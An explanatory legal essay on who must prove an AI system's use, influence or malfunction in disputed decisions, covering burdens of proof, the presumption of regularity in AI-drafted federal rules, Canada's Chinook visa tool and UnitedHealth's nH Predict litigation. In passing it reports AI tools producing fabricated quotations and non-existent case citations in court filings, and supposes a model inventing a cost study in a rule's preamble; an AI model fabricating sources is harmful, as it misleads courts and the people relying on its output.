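# Who should have to prove what when an AI's part in a decision is disputed

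## Burdens of proof, presumptions and what can be disputed about an AI's role

A burden of proof determines which side in a dispute has to bring evidence of a fact, and which side loses if the fact never becomes clear. A presumption is a fact the court takes as true until somebody proves otherwise. Both matter a great deal when a person blames an AI system for a decision, because the company that built the system (the developer) or the body that used it (the deployer) holds most of the evidence. American courts presume that officials follow proper procedure, and English courts have long presumed that computers work. The European Union recently added presumptions in favour of injured people to its product liability law.

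Suppose a city agency refuses a woman's application for a housing allowance. The letter gives her irregular income as the reason, and a neighbour's letter contains the identical sentence. She suspects that software made the decision, but the agency replies that an official did.

### Use, influence and malfunction

The agency's reply is compatible with nearly everything she suspects, even though it sounds like a denial. The official may have read the whole file unaided, or may have glanced at a risk score and clicked to approve a refusal the software had already drafted, and in both cases an official decided.

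Her suspicion covers three separate facts: use (somebody ran an AI system while handling her application), influence (the system's output affected the outcome), and malfunction (the system was defective, or went wrong on her file). Proving influence also proves use, but otherwise proving one does not settle the others. If an access log shows that the official opened her score, she has proved use, but the official may already have made up their mind. If an email shows that the official simply followed the score, she has proved influence, but the score may have been right. If an audit finds that the tool misreads payslips from part-time jobs, she has proved a defect, but perhaps nobody ran the tool on her file.

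Influence and malfunction are separate issues in real disputes too. *Yes, Your CEO's AI Prompts May Be Discoverable (and Can Be Problematic)*, by the law firm Cooley, describes a case in which chat records showed a chief executive acting on a chatbot's suggestion to set up an internal project. The project's aim was to renegotiate a payment tied to the purchase of a company or, failing that, to take the company over. The records are unusually clear evidence of influence, and the dispute as described does not depend on whether the chatbot malfunctioned.

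The number of these facts the applicant needs depends on her complaint. If she complains that no human considered her case, use and influence are enough. If she sues the developer over a faulty product, she probably needs all three. If the income figure in the letter is simply wrong, she can appeal on that ground without mentioning the software.

### Producing evidence and persuading

Courts must decide cases even when the facts are unclear. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) gives this as the reason most legal systems share the concept of a burden of proof, though the details vary by country and field of law.

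American law divides the burden of proof into two parts. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence on a point for the court to consider it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The housing applicant meets the burden of production by giving the tribunal evidence such as the neighbour's letter and a public contract for scoring software. The agency does not have to answer if she brings nothing, and even if she brings enough to be heard, she still has to persuade the tribunal.

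A standard of proof sets how convinced the tribunal must be. In most civil cases it is the preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. Under that standard, the applicant wins if the tribunal puts the probability of influence at 51% and loses if it puts it at exactly 50%. The Supreme Court of the United States pointed out in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) that a standard of this kind can apply only to the burden of persuasion.

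That case concerned the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, under which an injured worker won a claim if the evidence was evenly balanced. A coal miner and the widow of another injured worker had both won before administrative judges who considered the evidence equal. The US Supreme Court struck the rule down by six votes to three, because federal procedure law puts the burden of persuasion on whoever seeks the award. For veterans, the rule is the reverse. As the Court described in *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025), a statute rooted in policy from after the Civil War requires the Department of Veterans Affairs to favour the claimant whenever the evidence is in "approximate balance".

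So a miner and a veteran with equally good evidence could get opposite decisions. This has even happened within a single case. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the US Supreme Court recounted how the parents of a boy with learning disabilities challenged the education plan his school district had offered. After a three-day hearing, an administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden of persuasion on the parents, and ruled for the district. A federal court then held that the district bore the burden. The administrative judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court mentioned no new evidence between the two rulings, and it ultimately put the burden back on the parents.

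The Court also remarked that very few cases are truly balanced, which would mean that the burden of persuasion rarely decides one. Joshua Bufkin's claim is an example. Of four doctors, one diagnosed the disorder he claimed, two rejected the diagnosis and one thought it debatable, and the veterans' board did not find the evidence balanced. But the remark fits hearings where both sides bring reports and witnesses. If one side has the records and does not disclose them, the tribunal may have almost no evidence from either side, and the burden of persuasion then decides the case.

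### The same evidence under opposite presumptions

A rebuttable presumption usually starts from a fact that is easier to prove than the one presumed. Ondecko benefited from one. If a miner with black lung disease had worked in the mines for at least ten years, the law presumed that mining caused the disease until the other side proved otherwise. An equivalent for the housing applicant might require the tribunal to presume that a scoring tool influenced the refusal if she proves that the agency had the tool running in the office that handled her file.

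How much this helps her depends on what the agency must do to rebut the presumption. Under *Rule 301* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which applies unless a statute or another rule provides otherwise, the opponent only has to produce evidence against the presumed fact, and the burden of persuasion stays where it was. Under Idaho's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, evidence is sufficient if a reasonable person could conclude from it that the presumed fact is untrue. If the opponent produces nothing, the court must treat the fact as proved. North Dakota's *Rule 301. Presumptions in a Civil Case Generally* is stricter and makes the opponent prove that the presumed fact is probably untrue.

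Suppose the tribunal cannot resolve a conflict in the evidence: the official swears to having ignored the score, but the access log shows that the official opened it two minutes before refusing. Under the federal or Idaho version, the sworn statement is enough to rebut the presumption, so the applicant still has to persuade the tribunal and loses. She wins under the North Dakota version because the agency has to persuade. If the tribunal starts from the presumption that officials decide unaided, she loses under either version. A claimant therefore learns rather little from the phrase "rebuttable presumption" until she knows what counts as a rebuttal, and in particular whether an official's untestable statement is enough.

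### Disclosure, and what happens when the evidence is gone

Disclosure means handing over evidence to the other side, a court or a regulator; American courts call the pre-trial process discovery. The applicant would ask for the access log, her score and the tool's test results. Courts do order such disclosure, sometimes on a very large scale. The National Law Review reports that in December 2025 federal magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to give copyright plaintiffs millions of chat logs in which references to users were anonymised.

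An order to disclose evidence does not guarantee that the evidence produced is complete. In July 2026 The New York Times and other publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden and destroyed evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the publishers say that the company deleted conversation logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data for their articles. These are one side's allegations, but even large news organisations with experienced lawyers needed two years to be in a position to make them. A person refused a housing allowance has far fewer resources.

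If a party withholds, destroys or fails to keep evidence, a court may draw an adverse inference, concluding that the missing material would have hurt that party. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama did this in *Miller v. Regions Bank* (2026). Gregory Harp, an Alabama lawyer, had filed a brief containing four quotations that the judge could not find anywhere, and he denied that AI had written any of it. The court ordered him on 20 April to hand over his ChatGPT history, and he deleted the account on 23 April. The court inferred that the history would have shown ChatGPT generating the quotations. eDiscovery Today's *Career-Altering Sanctions* (2026) lists Harp's penalties, which included a public reprimand and a six-month suspension from practising in the district. The judge added in a footnote that the sanctions would stand whether or not Harp had used AI, because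 the quotations were false either way.

Few deployers will destroy evidence three days after a judge asks for it, as Harp did. The housing agency is more likely to lose its log to an overnight deletion schedule. In federal civil cases, the loss of electronic records is governed by Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted by IAALS (2016), a legal research institute in Denver. If a party should have kept a record for litigation and failed to take reasonable steps to do so, the court can order measures to cure the harm to the other side. It can presume that the record was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive the other side of it. An earlier version of the rule, quoted by the e-Discovery Team blog, generally barred sanctions for records lost through the routine, good-faith operation of a computer system.

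State courts can be tougher. In *Greater New York Mutual Insurance Company v. SKOUT Monitoring, LLC* (2026), a New York Supreme Court judge drew the inference against a cybersecurity firm for gross negligence. The firm's client accused it of missing the warning signs of a ransomware attack, and the firm had failed to keep staff messages, support tickets and historical alarm data. According to the Commercial Division Blog's *Court Imposes Spoliation Sanctions Against Cybersecurity Provider* (2026), much of the argument was about when the duty to preserve began. The housing agency could make the same argument. If it wiped the log on schedule before anyone could expect a claim, it probably breached no duty to preserve, and the applicant gets no inference in either court.

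### Why the imbalance is worse with AI

The parents in *Schaffer* argued that a litigant should not have to prove facts "peculiarly within the knowledge of his adversary". The Court called this their most plausible argument but rejected it because the parents had a right to see every record the school held on their child and to get an independent evaluation at public expense. The housing applicant may have no such rights, and even a cooperative agency may have little to show her when the system is an AI.

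In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) found that claimants in lawsuits over automated systems needed evidence to justify their requests for evidence. Some of the evidence no longer existed by the time anyone asked for it. Canadian immigration authorities, for instance, deleted the spreadsheets from one of their processing tools every day. Developers also update and withdraw models, so the version behind a disputed decision may no longer exist. Running the housing application through this year's model therefore gives little evidence about last year's refusal.

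Even if the old version is available, rerunning it may not show what it produced in the disputed case because, as Cen and colleagues note, the same input can lead to different outcomes. This is usually true of a language model, though not of a simple scoring formula. If an expert ran the application a hundred times and got sixty refusals, the tribunal would learn how the system tends to behave on such files, but only a log made at the time could settle what appeared on the official's screen that morning.

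The wording of a letter is also a poor guide to whether AI was used. The applicant noticed a sentence that also appeared in her neighbour's letter, but officials were copying standard paragraphs long before there were language models, and a letter that a model drafted from scratch may look personal. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, writes in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) that AI-generated text in federal regulations can pass undetected, so a would-be challenger does not know which rules to challenge. The agency itself may not know that AI was used, and could honestly but wrongly say that an official made the decision. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Prompts and Production*, warns organisations that employees may be using personal or unapproved AI tools that the IT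 department does not control and the legal department does not know about.

### Four questions for any rule

Different legal systems deal with all this through very different rules, and four questions make it possible to compare them.

In the housing case, the applicant must go first despite knowing the least, unless a presumption or a disclosure duty requires the agency to do so. If the agency can win by saying nothing, it has every reason to stay silent. It has a reason to look for the log if the tribunal will treat its silence as proof that the AI influenced the decision. A sworn statement from the official and a complete, timestamped log may both satisfy a burden of production, but an independent expert can check only the log. If the applicant bears the burden of persuasion, some refusals that a faulty tool produced will stand, while if the agency bears it, the agency will have to reopen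 some sound refusals at public expense.

A rule can do well on the last question and badly on the others. Suppose the agency must pay the allowance whenever it cannot disprove the software's influence. That may be fair to the applicant, who had no way to find out whether the software influenced the decision. But the agency might well prefer paying her to opening its system to inspection, and then nobody, including later applicants, learns whether the tool misreads payslips. In *Miller*, likewise, the inference let the judge deal with Harp but did not recover the chat history, and what Harp typed into ChatGPT remains unknown. The prospect of such an inference may persuade other lawyers to keep their accounts open. Economists have modelled this effect formally, and it depends on some demanding conditions.

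The opposite combination exists too. The parents in *Schaffer* bore the burden of persuasion, but they could read the school's records and bring in their own expert. A housing applicant with those rights might learn that the tool worked properly and that her income really was too irregular. She still wouldn't get the allowance, but she would have a reliable answer to her question.

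## The presumption of regularity and federal rules written with AI

If the housing agency were federal, an American court would presume that its official followed the required procedure, gave the court the whole file and decided for the reasons stated, unless a challenger brought clear evidence to the contrary. This is the presumption of regularity, which judges apply to federal officials generally. Courts developed it for decisions that people made on paper, and federal agencies now benefit from it when they use AI to write regulations.

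### From seized patents to the census

Judges usually trace the modern doctrine to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Chemical Foundation, Inc.* (1926). After the First World War, the American government sold seized German chemical patents, for $271,850 in all, to a new company called the Chemical Foundation. Officials had planned the company, and Francis Garvan, who signed the patents over on the government's behalf, was also its president. The government later sued to undo the sale, alleging that manufacturers had deceived the President and his officials. Two lower courts found no deception. The Supreme Court also ruled against the government and let the sale stand. It presumed that the official who authorised the sale had done his duty, and it would not review his reasons or the facts behind them.

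Gavoor and Platt (2021), in *A History, Taxonomy and Qualified Defense of the Presumption of Regularity*, consider the 1926 case a weak basis for the presumption. Earlier courts had mostly used the presumption to fill gaps in the evidence about technicalities, and ordinary contrary evidence could rebut it. In the 1926 case the Court required "clear evidence", apparently without realising that it had raised the standard, and the cases it cited do not justify the change. Gavoor and Platt found at least 14 situations in which federal courts now apply the presumption, each with its own definition.

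Four Supreme Court decisions between 1936 and 1941, all called *Morgan*, extended the protection to officials' thinking. The Secretary of Agriculture had capped the fees that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. In the first decision, the Court held that the official who decides must personally consider the evidence. The agents later got to question the Secretary, who testified at length about how much of the record he had studied and which subordinates he had consulted. In the last, the Court said that the Secretary should never have been questioned. Nobody may question a judge about how he reached a judgment, and the Court thought officials deserved the same respect. Kranz (2025), in *When Government Gets It Right*, finds the same idea in a 1907 railway tax case, in which the Court compared the members of a state board to a jury.

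These two *Morgan* rulings are hard to reconcile, because the official must consider the evidence but a challenger normally may not ask whether he did.

In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court reviewed the Secretary of Transportation's approval of funding for a motorway through a park in Memphis. Federal law barred him from funding such a road if a "feasible and prudent" alternative existed, and he had not explained why no alternative would do. The Court gave him the presumption of regularity, but said that it did not shield his decision from a "thorough, probing, in-depth review". For that review, the agency must hand over the administrative record, which is the material it relied on. The judge may question officials if they gave no explanation at the time, but if they did give one, a challenger can question them only after making a "strong showing of bad faith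 or improper behavior".

The agency has a burden of production, which it meets by filing the record and its stated reasons. The challenger has the burden of persuading the court that the record is incomplete or the reasons are false. Under the "clear evidence" standard, a 51% probability that the challenger is right is not enough.

*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the best-known case in which challengers overcame the presumption. The Secretary of Commerce wanted to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The records the government first produced were consistent with this account. Further documents, which both sides later agreed belonged in the record, showed that the Act had played an insignificant part in the decision. The Court considered the question a reasonable policy choice on the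 evidence, but sent the decision back because the stated reason was "contrived". According to Gavoor and Platt, the Court had never before struck down an agency's action for pretext.

### What a challenger has to find

Suppose the federal housing department repeals a rule requiring landlords to test carbon monoxide alarms in subsidised flats, and a tenants' group sues. The court will presume that the department took the required steps, that its file is complete, and that the stated reason (the cost to small landlords) is the real one. It will not presume that the repeal is sensible. If the department's own file contains evidence that testing costs two dollars a flat and saves lives, the tenants can win on that evidence without accusing anybody of lying. The Supreme Court confirmed in a 1983 case about car safety that the presumption does not cover the substance of a decision.

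It is much harder to prove that cost was not the real reason. Kranz lists the kinds of evidence that have persuaded judges: public statements that contradict the official explanation, documents released under freedom of information law, reports by government auditors, unusual speed, and protests or resignations by career staff. In *Tummino v. Von Eschenbach* (2006), political decision-makers at the Food and Drug Administration had overridden a scientific committee, and the court relied heavily on an auditors' report when it allowed the challengers to look beyond the record. In *WildEarth Guardians v. U.S. Forest Service* (2010), the challengers obtained documents through a freedom of information request that the agency had wrongly left out of the record. Such cases are rare, but Kranz found examples under Presidents Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden.

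If a challenger succeeds, the court may hold a hearing, order the agency to complete its file, or let the challenger demand documents and question officials under oath. But nearly all the evidence that persuades courts to do this comes from outside the file, so the tenants' group needs a leak, an indiscreet minister or a lucky records request. Cen and colleagues found the same problem in lawsuits over automated systems, where challengers need evidence to get access to evidence.

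### What agencies have done with AI

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually requires an agency making a rule to publish a proposal, consider public comments, and publish a final version with a preamble that explains its reasons. Repealing a rule takes the same steps. Much of this work is writing. Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that language models can already produce plausible prose quickly, even on technical subjects.

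In the summer of 2025 the Washington Post obtained a plan by the U.S. DOGE Service, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, to rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. The plan would automate research, writing and the analysis of public comments, which DOGE claimed would save 93% of the working hours. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* (2025) describes a tool that helps agencies find unnecessary or unlawful rules. People would still check the results, but Dooling's *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* points out that the plan's slides gave lawyers 30 minutes for each proposed and final rule.

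The housing department was a centre of this work. WIRED reported in August 2025 that DOGE staff based there were developing SweetREX, a tool that looks for parts of regulations that no statute requires and speeds up replacing them.

Agencies' use of AI did not depend on DOGE, which has since disbanded. Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, sees why people might now dismiss DOGE's announcement as marketing. But Dooling cites a report by the journalist Jesse Coburn that the Department of Transportation used Google's Gemini to write safety regulations. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports that speakers on a July 2026 panel said agency staff had been using AI on rules for years.

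There is good evidence that agencies use AI to write rules, but it consists of plans, tools and staff accounts. A tenants' group would need to know whether an agency used AI to write one particular rule.

### Dooling's argument

Bridget Dooling's 2026 paper on the presumption starts from that gap. Challengers cannot identify AI-written rules from the text alone, and according to her abstract, reprinted on Legal Theory Blog, agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings. The public has never really known who writes what in a regulation, including which staff members worked on it or whether an industry group supplied a paragraph. Dooling thinks this may have been acceptable while everybody could assume agencies controlled how their own rules were written. Contractors had already weakened that assumption, and in her view AI "undermines it completely".

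The argument applies unevenly to use, influence and malfunction. Suppose a model drafted the preamble to the alarm repeal and invented a study of landlords' costs. The tenants can discover that the study doesn't exist and attack the rule on ordinary grounds, because the presumption does not cover the quality of the reasoning. They can also check whether the model misdescribed the public comments by comparing them with the preamble. But if the preamble is fluent and accurate, the file may not show that a model wrote it, or that the department adopted its reasoning because the model suggested it. The presumption therefore protects the agency most when the AI's output looks sound. Courts will tend to hear about AI in rulemaking through its most obvious errors, which are a poor guide to how often agencies use it.

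Dooling thinks it would matter if the tenants could prove that a model wrote the preamble, even if the preamble was accurate. She argues that an official who has a legal duty to give reasons may not hand the writing to anyone else, whether a lobbyist, a contractor or a machine. Writing is part of how people test their reasons, and judges sometimes find that they can't justify in writing a view they held confidently. She applies this even when officials edit a draft, because a busy person tends to accept the framing already on the page. She does not expect Cabinet secretaries to draft rules themselves, since a rule is the product of the whole agency, and she accepts AI for tasks such as finding regulations that refer to repealed statutes.

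Courts would have to go some way beyond existing doctrine to accept all of this. They already let decision-makers rely on staff to manage large records and thousands of comments, and a career official who carefully checks a model's summary has not obviously considered less than one who skims a colleague's. The comparison with contractors is less favourable to agencies. In *Regulatory Body Shops*, Dooling and Potter warn that relying on contractors to write rules can breach the Administrative Procedure Act, but they recognise that some agencies lack the staff to do the work and propose ways to manage the risk. If the objection is to outsiders writing the government's reasons, it already applied to contractors before agencies used AI.

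A narrower claim fits the existing cases better. Suppose the department had already decided to repeal the alarm rule to meet a quota of repeals, and then asked a model for the best available justification. The cost to landlords would be a reason found after the decision, as the Voting Rights Act was in the census case, whether the model or a junior lawyer found it. The model just makes such reasons very easy to produce, and probably better written.

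To prove this, the tenants would need to know what the department asked the model and when, and the best evidence would be the prompts. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies effectively insulate their decisions from oversight if they fail to create records of their use of AI. Even if the department keeps a prompt, the court may never see it, because agencies commonly leave internal deliberations out of the administrative record. In *Oceana, Inc. v. Ross* (2019), a federal appeals court held that an agency need not even list what it withheld unless there is a substantial showing that something was wrong.

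The tenants could still rely on the older signs of irregularity, but AI makes at least one of them harder to interpret. If a department had answered 40,000 comments in three days in 2015, a judge would reasonably have concluded that nobody had read them. Now the department can reply, perhaps truthfully, that software sorted the comments overnight and staff then read the ones that mattered.

### Whether the presumption should cover AI

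Defenders of the presumption have a serious practical argument. Agencies make mistakes in large files, and Kranz explains that the presumption stops small ones from derailing a court's review or paralysing the executive. If mere suspicion of AI were enough to open the file, almost every lawsuit against a rule would allege that AI was used. Dooling's point about undetectable text explains why the tenants cannot prove that a model wrote the preamble, but it also means that an innocent department cannot easily prove that its staff did.

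Deference also has a constitutional argument behind it, which is that federal judges should not run the executive branch. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes deference as a form of restraint by which courts preserve their own standing. This is a good reason for a judge not to second-guess the alarm policy, but a weaker reason not to ask who drafted the preamble, because that is a question of fact and answering it does not change the policy.

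The argument for protecting candid discussion is stronger. A conscientious official might ask a model for the strongest case against the repeal, or for the most embarrassing question a senator could ask. Those prompts would look bad in a newspaper. If officials expect opponents to read them, some will stop asking, and others will use private accounts that leave the agency with no records. But the department could disclose that a model drafted the section on costs without disclosing any prompts.

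The last argument is that bad faith is rare. Some of the scholars Kranz cites base the presumption on a century of mostly lawful and truthful behaviour by government lawyers and decision-makers. That record is evidence of how often officials lie, and it does not transfer well to AI. An official who signs a fluent but unchecked AI summary of public comments is not lying, and may sincerely believe that the agency considered the comments. Honest people do this because they are busy and the summary looks fine. The record is very weak evidence of how often officials sign unchecked summaries, which may not be rare given a plan that allots half an hour of legal review to each rule.

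This is a reason to treat the facts separately. Courts could keep presuming that officials' statements are true but infer nothing from the absence of a statement. At present an agency says nothing about AI, and a challenger needs clear evidence before a court will look into whether the agency used it. If the department had to state in the preamble whether a model drafted any of the rule, courts would presume that the statement was true, which would usually end the dispute. A leaked prompt log that contradicted the statement would be the kind of showing that *Overton Park* requires. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) notes pending legislation on AI in rulemaking, so Congress could settle the question without waiting for a test case.

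Gavoor and Platt would change the standard of proof as well. They favour a limited presumption that senior officials completed routine formal steps, which a challenger could rebut by showing that the officials more likely than not failed to complete them. They think motives deserve closer scrutiny than formalities. Under their version, the tenants' group would still have to find evidence about the department's use of AI, but an email from one drafter might be enough.

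### How far judges have withdrawn their trust since 2025

Many federal judges have stopped giving the government the benefit of the doubt, for reasons unrelated to AI. Goodman, Watt and colleagues (2026), in *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation*, have been collecting cases since January 2025 for Just Security, an online law and policy journal. By November 2025 they had 26 cases in which courts raised concerns that the government had not complied with orders, more than 60 in which courts distrusted what it told them, and 68 in which courts found its actions arbitrary and capricious. By March 2026 the number of cases in which courts distrusted what the government told them had reached 90, according to Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action*.

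The news organisation ProPublica used a stricter test in July 2026. It reviewed hundreds of cases in which judges had criticised Justice Department lawyers and found more than 40 that explicitly mention the presumption of regularity. About half came from districts, such as Washington, D.C. and Maryland, that hear many of the cases against the administration and have many judges nominated by Democratic presidents. But Republican appointees have written some of the harshest rulings. In Rhode Island, Mary McElroy, a Trump appointee, found that prosecutors had withheld information and misrepresented facts while seeking the medical records of transgender children. The Justice Department told ProPublica that it stands behind its lawyers' professionalism and good faith.

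Some of these cases show how challengers can overcome the record rule. The government said that it was laying off a large part of the Department of Education's staff to make the department more efficient, but officials had publicly said that the aim was to shut it down. The court noted the mismatch, ordered the government to complete the record, and allowed limited discovery into the real reason. In another case, the government relied on the presumption to defend giving DOGE staff access to confidential personnel files, but the court held that evidence of haste and chaos had rebutted the presumption. As Just Security observes, challengers used to struggle to find this sort of evidence because officials knew better than to publish it.

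The Supreme Court moved in the same direction in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), about the President's attempt to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve. The law allows removal only for cause, and the government's lawyer asked the Court to presume that the President's stated cause was genuine, but the majority declined. Chief Justice John Roberts repeated his line from the census case that deference does not oblige a court to show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* (2026) reads this as permission to examine a president's motives, though it says the Court may only have set a high bar for "cause" in the special case of the Federal Reserve. Justice Clarence Thomas thought that precedent required the Court to presume the President's reasons valid. The New Digest's *Cooking Up A Mess* calls such a loose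 power to review presidential decisions for pretext "potentially destabilizing in the extreme".

Judges still often apply the presumption. Neither ProPublica nor Just Security counts the cases in which a judge simply believed the government, and those are probably far more numerous than the ones they count. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that wants judges to be more sceptical, concedes that most of them still take the Justice Department's assertions at face value. The Supreme Court has also repeatedly granted the administration interim relief despite claims that it was acting irregularly.

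The rulings also provide little evidence about AI. In the cases that ProPublica describes, judges lost patience because officials' statements contradicted each other, the documents or known dates. In one filing, officials claimed that a detainee had a drugs conviction from 2009, when he would have been four years old. Judges also found that the government had filed AI-generated statements citing cases that do not exist, but a judge can easily check whether a case exists, and would object just as much if a lawyer had made it up. None of this shows that AI-drafted rules are unreliable, or that the officials who publish them are dishonest. Officials can be honest and still issue a preamble that no human being has thought through, and they can write pretexts without using AI.

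The distinction matters because the distrust may not last. Just Security suggests that a future administration that behaves normally might win back the benefit of the doubt. Gavoor and Platt argue that no administration should lose it across all cases, because irregular conduct is relevant only to the case in which it happened. If they are right, the tenants' group could not use a false statement in an immigration case to get access to the file on the alarm rule. Once judges trust the government again, a challenger will still be unable to tell which rules a model wrote.

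In response to the false statements, Christine O'Hearn, a federal judge in New Jersey, announced that she would no longer accept the government's factual claims unless somebody with personal knowledge swore to them. The same requirement may be useful for AI-drafted rules, because the department would have to find out who produced the text. That person is usually not the one who signed it. For example, the housing secretary could honestly swear that staff had written the preamble if only the employee who typed the prompt knew that an AI had written it.

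## Visa refusals, insurance denials and credit scores: did a person decide?

Many deployers admit that they use software but dispute its influence. They say that the software arranged the file or suggested a date, and then a trained person decided. Immigration departments, insurers and credit agencies have all given this answer. It is hard to disprove, partly because it is often at least partly true. A deployer can even accept responsibility for a tool's output and still deny that the output changed anything in a particular case.

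### What the visa officer saw

In *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), the Federal Court of Canada reviewed the refusal of a study permit to Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian whom a Canadian university had accepted for a master's degree in management. The visa officer refused the permit because she doubted that Mehrara would go home after her studies. The officer recorded in her notes that she had processed the file "with the assistance of Chinook 3+".

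Chinook, the tool whose output the immigration department deleted every day, is based on Excel and dates from 2018, when applications for temporary visas were growing. One part shows an applicant's details, such as age and marital status, in columns, and the officer can open the original documents at the same time. Another part offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt. The spreadsheet also holds the officer's working notes, which the user manual compares to post-it notes, and any risk indicators, which are warnings about types of applicant. Some of these indicators start with an algorithm that searches old applications for patterns linked to fraud or other trouble.

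Mehrara's lawyers argued that the court could not review the decision without seeing what the officer had seen. They had not filed a motion for the records because none were left to produce. Justice Michael Battista decided the point anyway. He considered the working notes irrelevant because a reviewing court judges an officer's final reasons. No risk indicator appeared on Mehrara's file, and the officer testified that she did not know what the indicators were. Everything else on the spreadsheet was also in the department's main case system. Battista found no connection between the missing records and the error Mehrara alleged.

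The court could rule on that error without the spreadsheet. Mehrara mainly argued that the officer's reasons did not fit the evidence. Battista could check this by reading both, and he agreed with her. The officer had not explained, for example, why Mehrara would be less likely to return to Iran if she brought her son and left her husband there. The court set the refusal aside and sent the application to a different officer. Mehrara won much as the housing applicant could win by appealing against a wrong income figure without mentioning the software.

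The finding about influence is less convincing. The applicant's documents were in the main system, but the deleted spreadsheet was the record of how they had looked on the officer's screen. Mehrara's lawyer, quoted by Cen and colleagues, asked whether an officer who works from a "truncated single row of evidence" is really making the decision. Her expert, the immigration lawyer William Tao, admitted in an affidavit of 1,105 pages, including exhibits, that he did not know whether officers were still being shown historical trends. Battista concluded that this missing information raised no concern, although the department presumably knew what its own software displayed.

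Mehrara's lawyers also asked the court to stop presuming, in Chinook cases, that officers had considered all the evidence. Battista refused, and he dismissed their estimate of how little time the officer had spent on the file because it was untested. He warned that the daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly for files with risk indicators, but the department faced no consequences for it. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on the blog Administrative Law Matters, says applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about such technology, though it doubts that Chinook counts as AI.

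Other applicants have done no better. In a case described by Mondaq, a legal news site, Espinosa Cotacachi pointed out that an officer had refused her and her relatives for similar reasons. The court replied that the family had filed the same documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), there was no evidence that the officer had used Chinook. The court added that even proven use would not matter without "clear evidence" of unfairness, a phrase also used to protect American officials.

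### An insurer that promised clinicians

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to America's public health insurance for older people. After a hospital stay, patients often need weeks in a nursing facility, and naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, reviews whether the insurer should keep paying. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients and the estates of deceased patients allege that a naviHealth tool, nH Predict, took over these decisions. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of six million others, and predicts how long the patient will need to stay. The plaintiffs allege that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed those who did not.

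UnitedHealth Group (2026) gives a different account in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*. It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. They pass doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient and do not rely on nH Predict. According to the company, the tool is meant to help families and staff plan the patient's discharge, for instance by arranging care at home.

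Even on this account, nH Predict has some influence. Coordinators use it to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. UnitedHealth emphasises that the coordinator's clinical judgement determines the schedule. But because of the prediction, a doctor who has never seen it might consider a patient's case on day 14 instead of day 21. If the doctor then denied further care, that decision would be the doctor's alone, but the tool would have affected when the question came up.

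Most of the plaintiffs' claims failed because federal Medicare law displaces state law on the subject. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let two claims continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. A court can decide whether the company kept that promise without deciding which patients were entitled to more care.

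The promise changes the effect of arguing that a person decided. In *Mehrara*, the tool's records were irrelevant because the court took the view that the officer had decided. In the UnitedHealth case, the court mainly has to find out whether clinicians decided, so evidence about the tool is relevant. The promise also means the plaintiffs don't have to prove a malfunction. If the company promised that a doctor would decide and used an algorithm instead, it broke the contract even if the algorithm was flawless.

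UnitedHealth then asked the court to divide disclosure into two stages. The first would cover only whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the cases of the eight named plaintiffs, and the rest would follow only if their claims survived. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins found that the company was proposing to litigate the entire case for eight people and then possibly do it again. The September 2025 order prevented UnitedHealth from limiting the search to a handful of files, where a pattern would be hardest to see, but it did not itself require the company to hand over any document.

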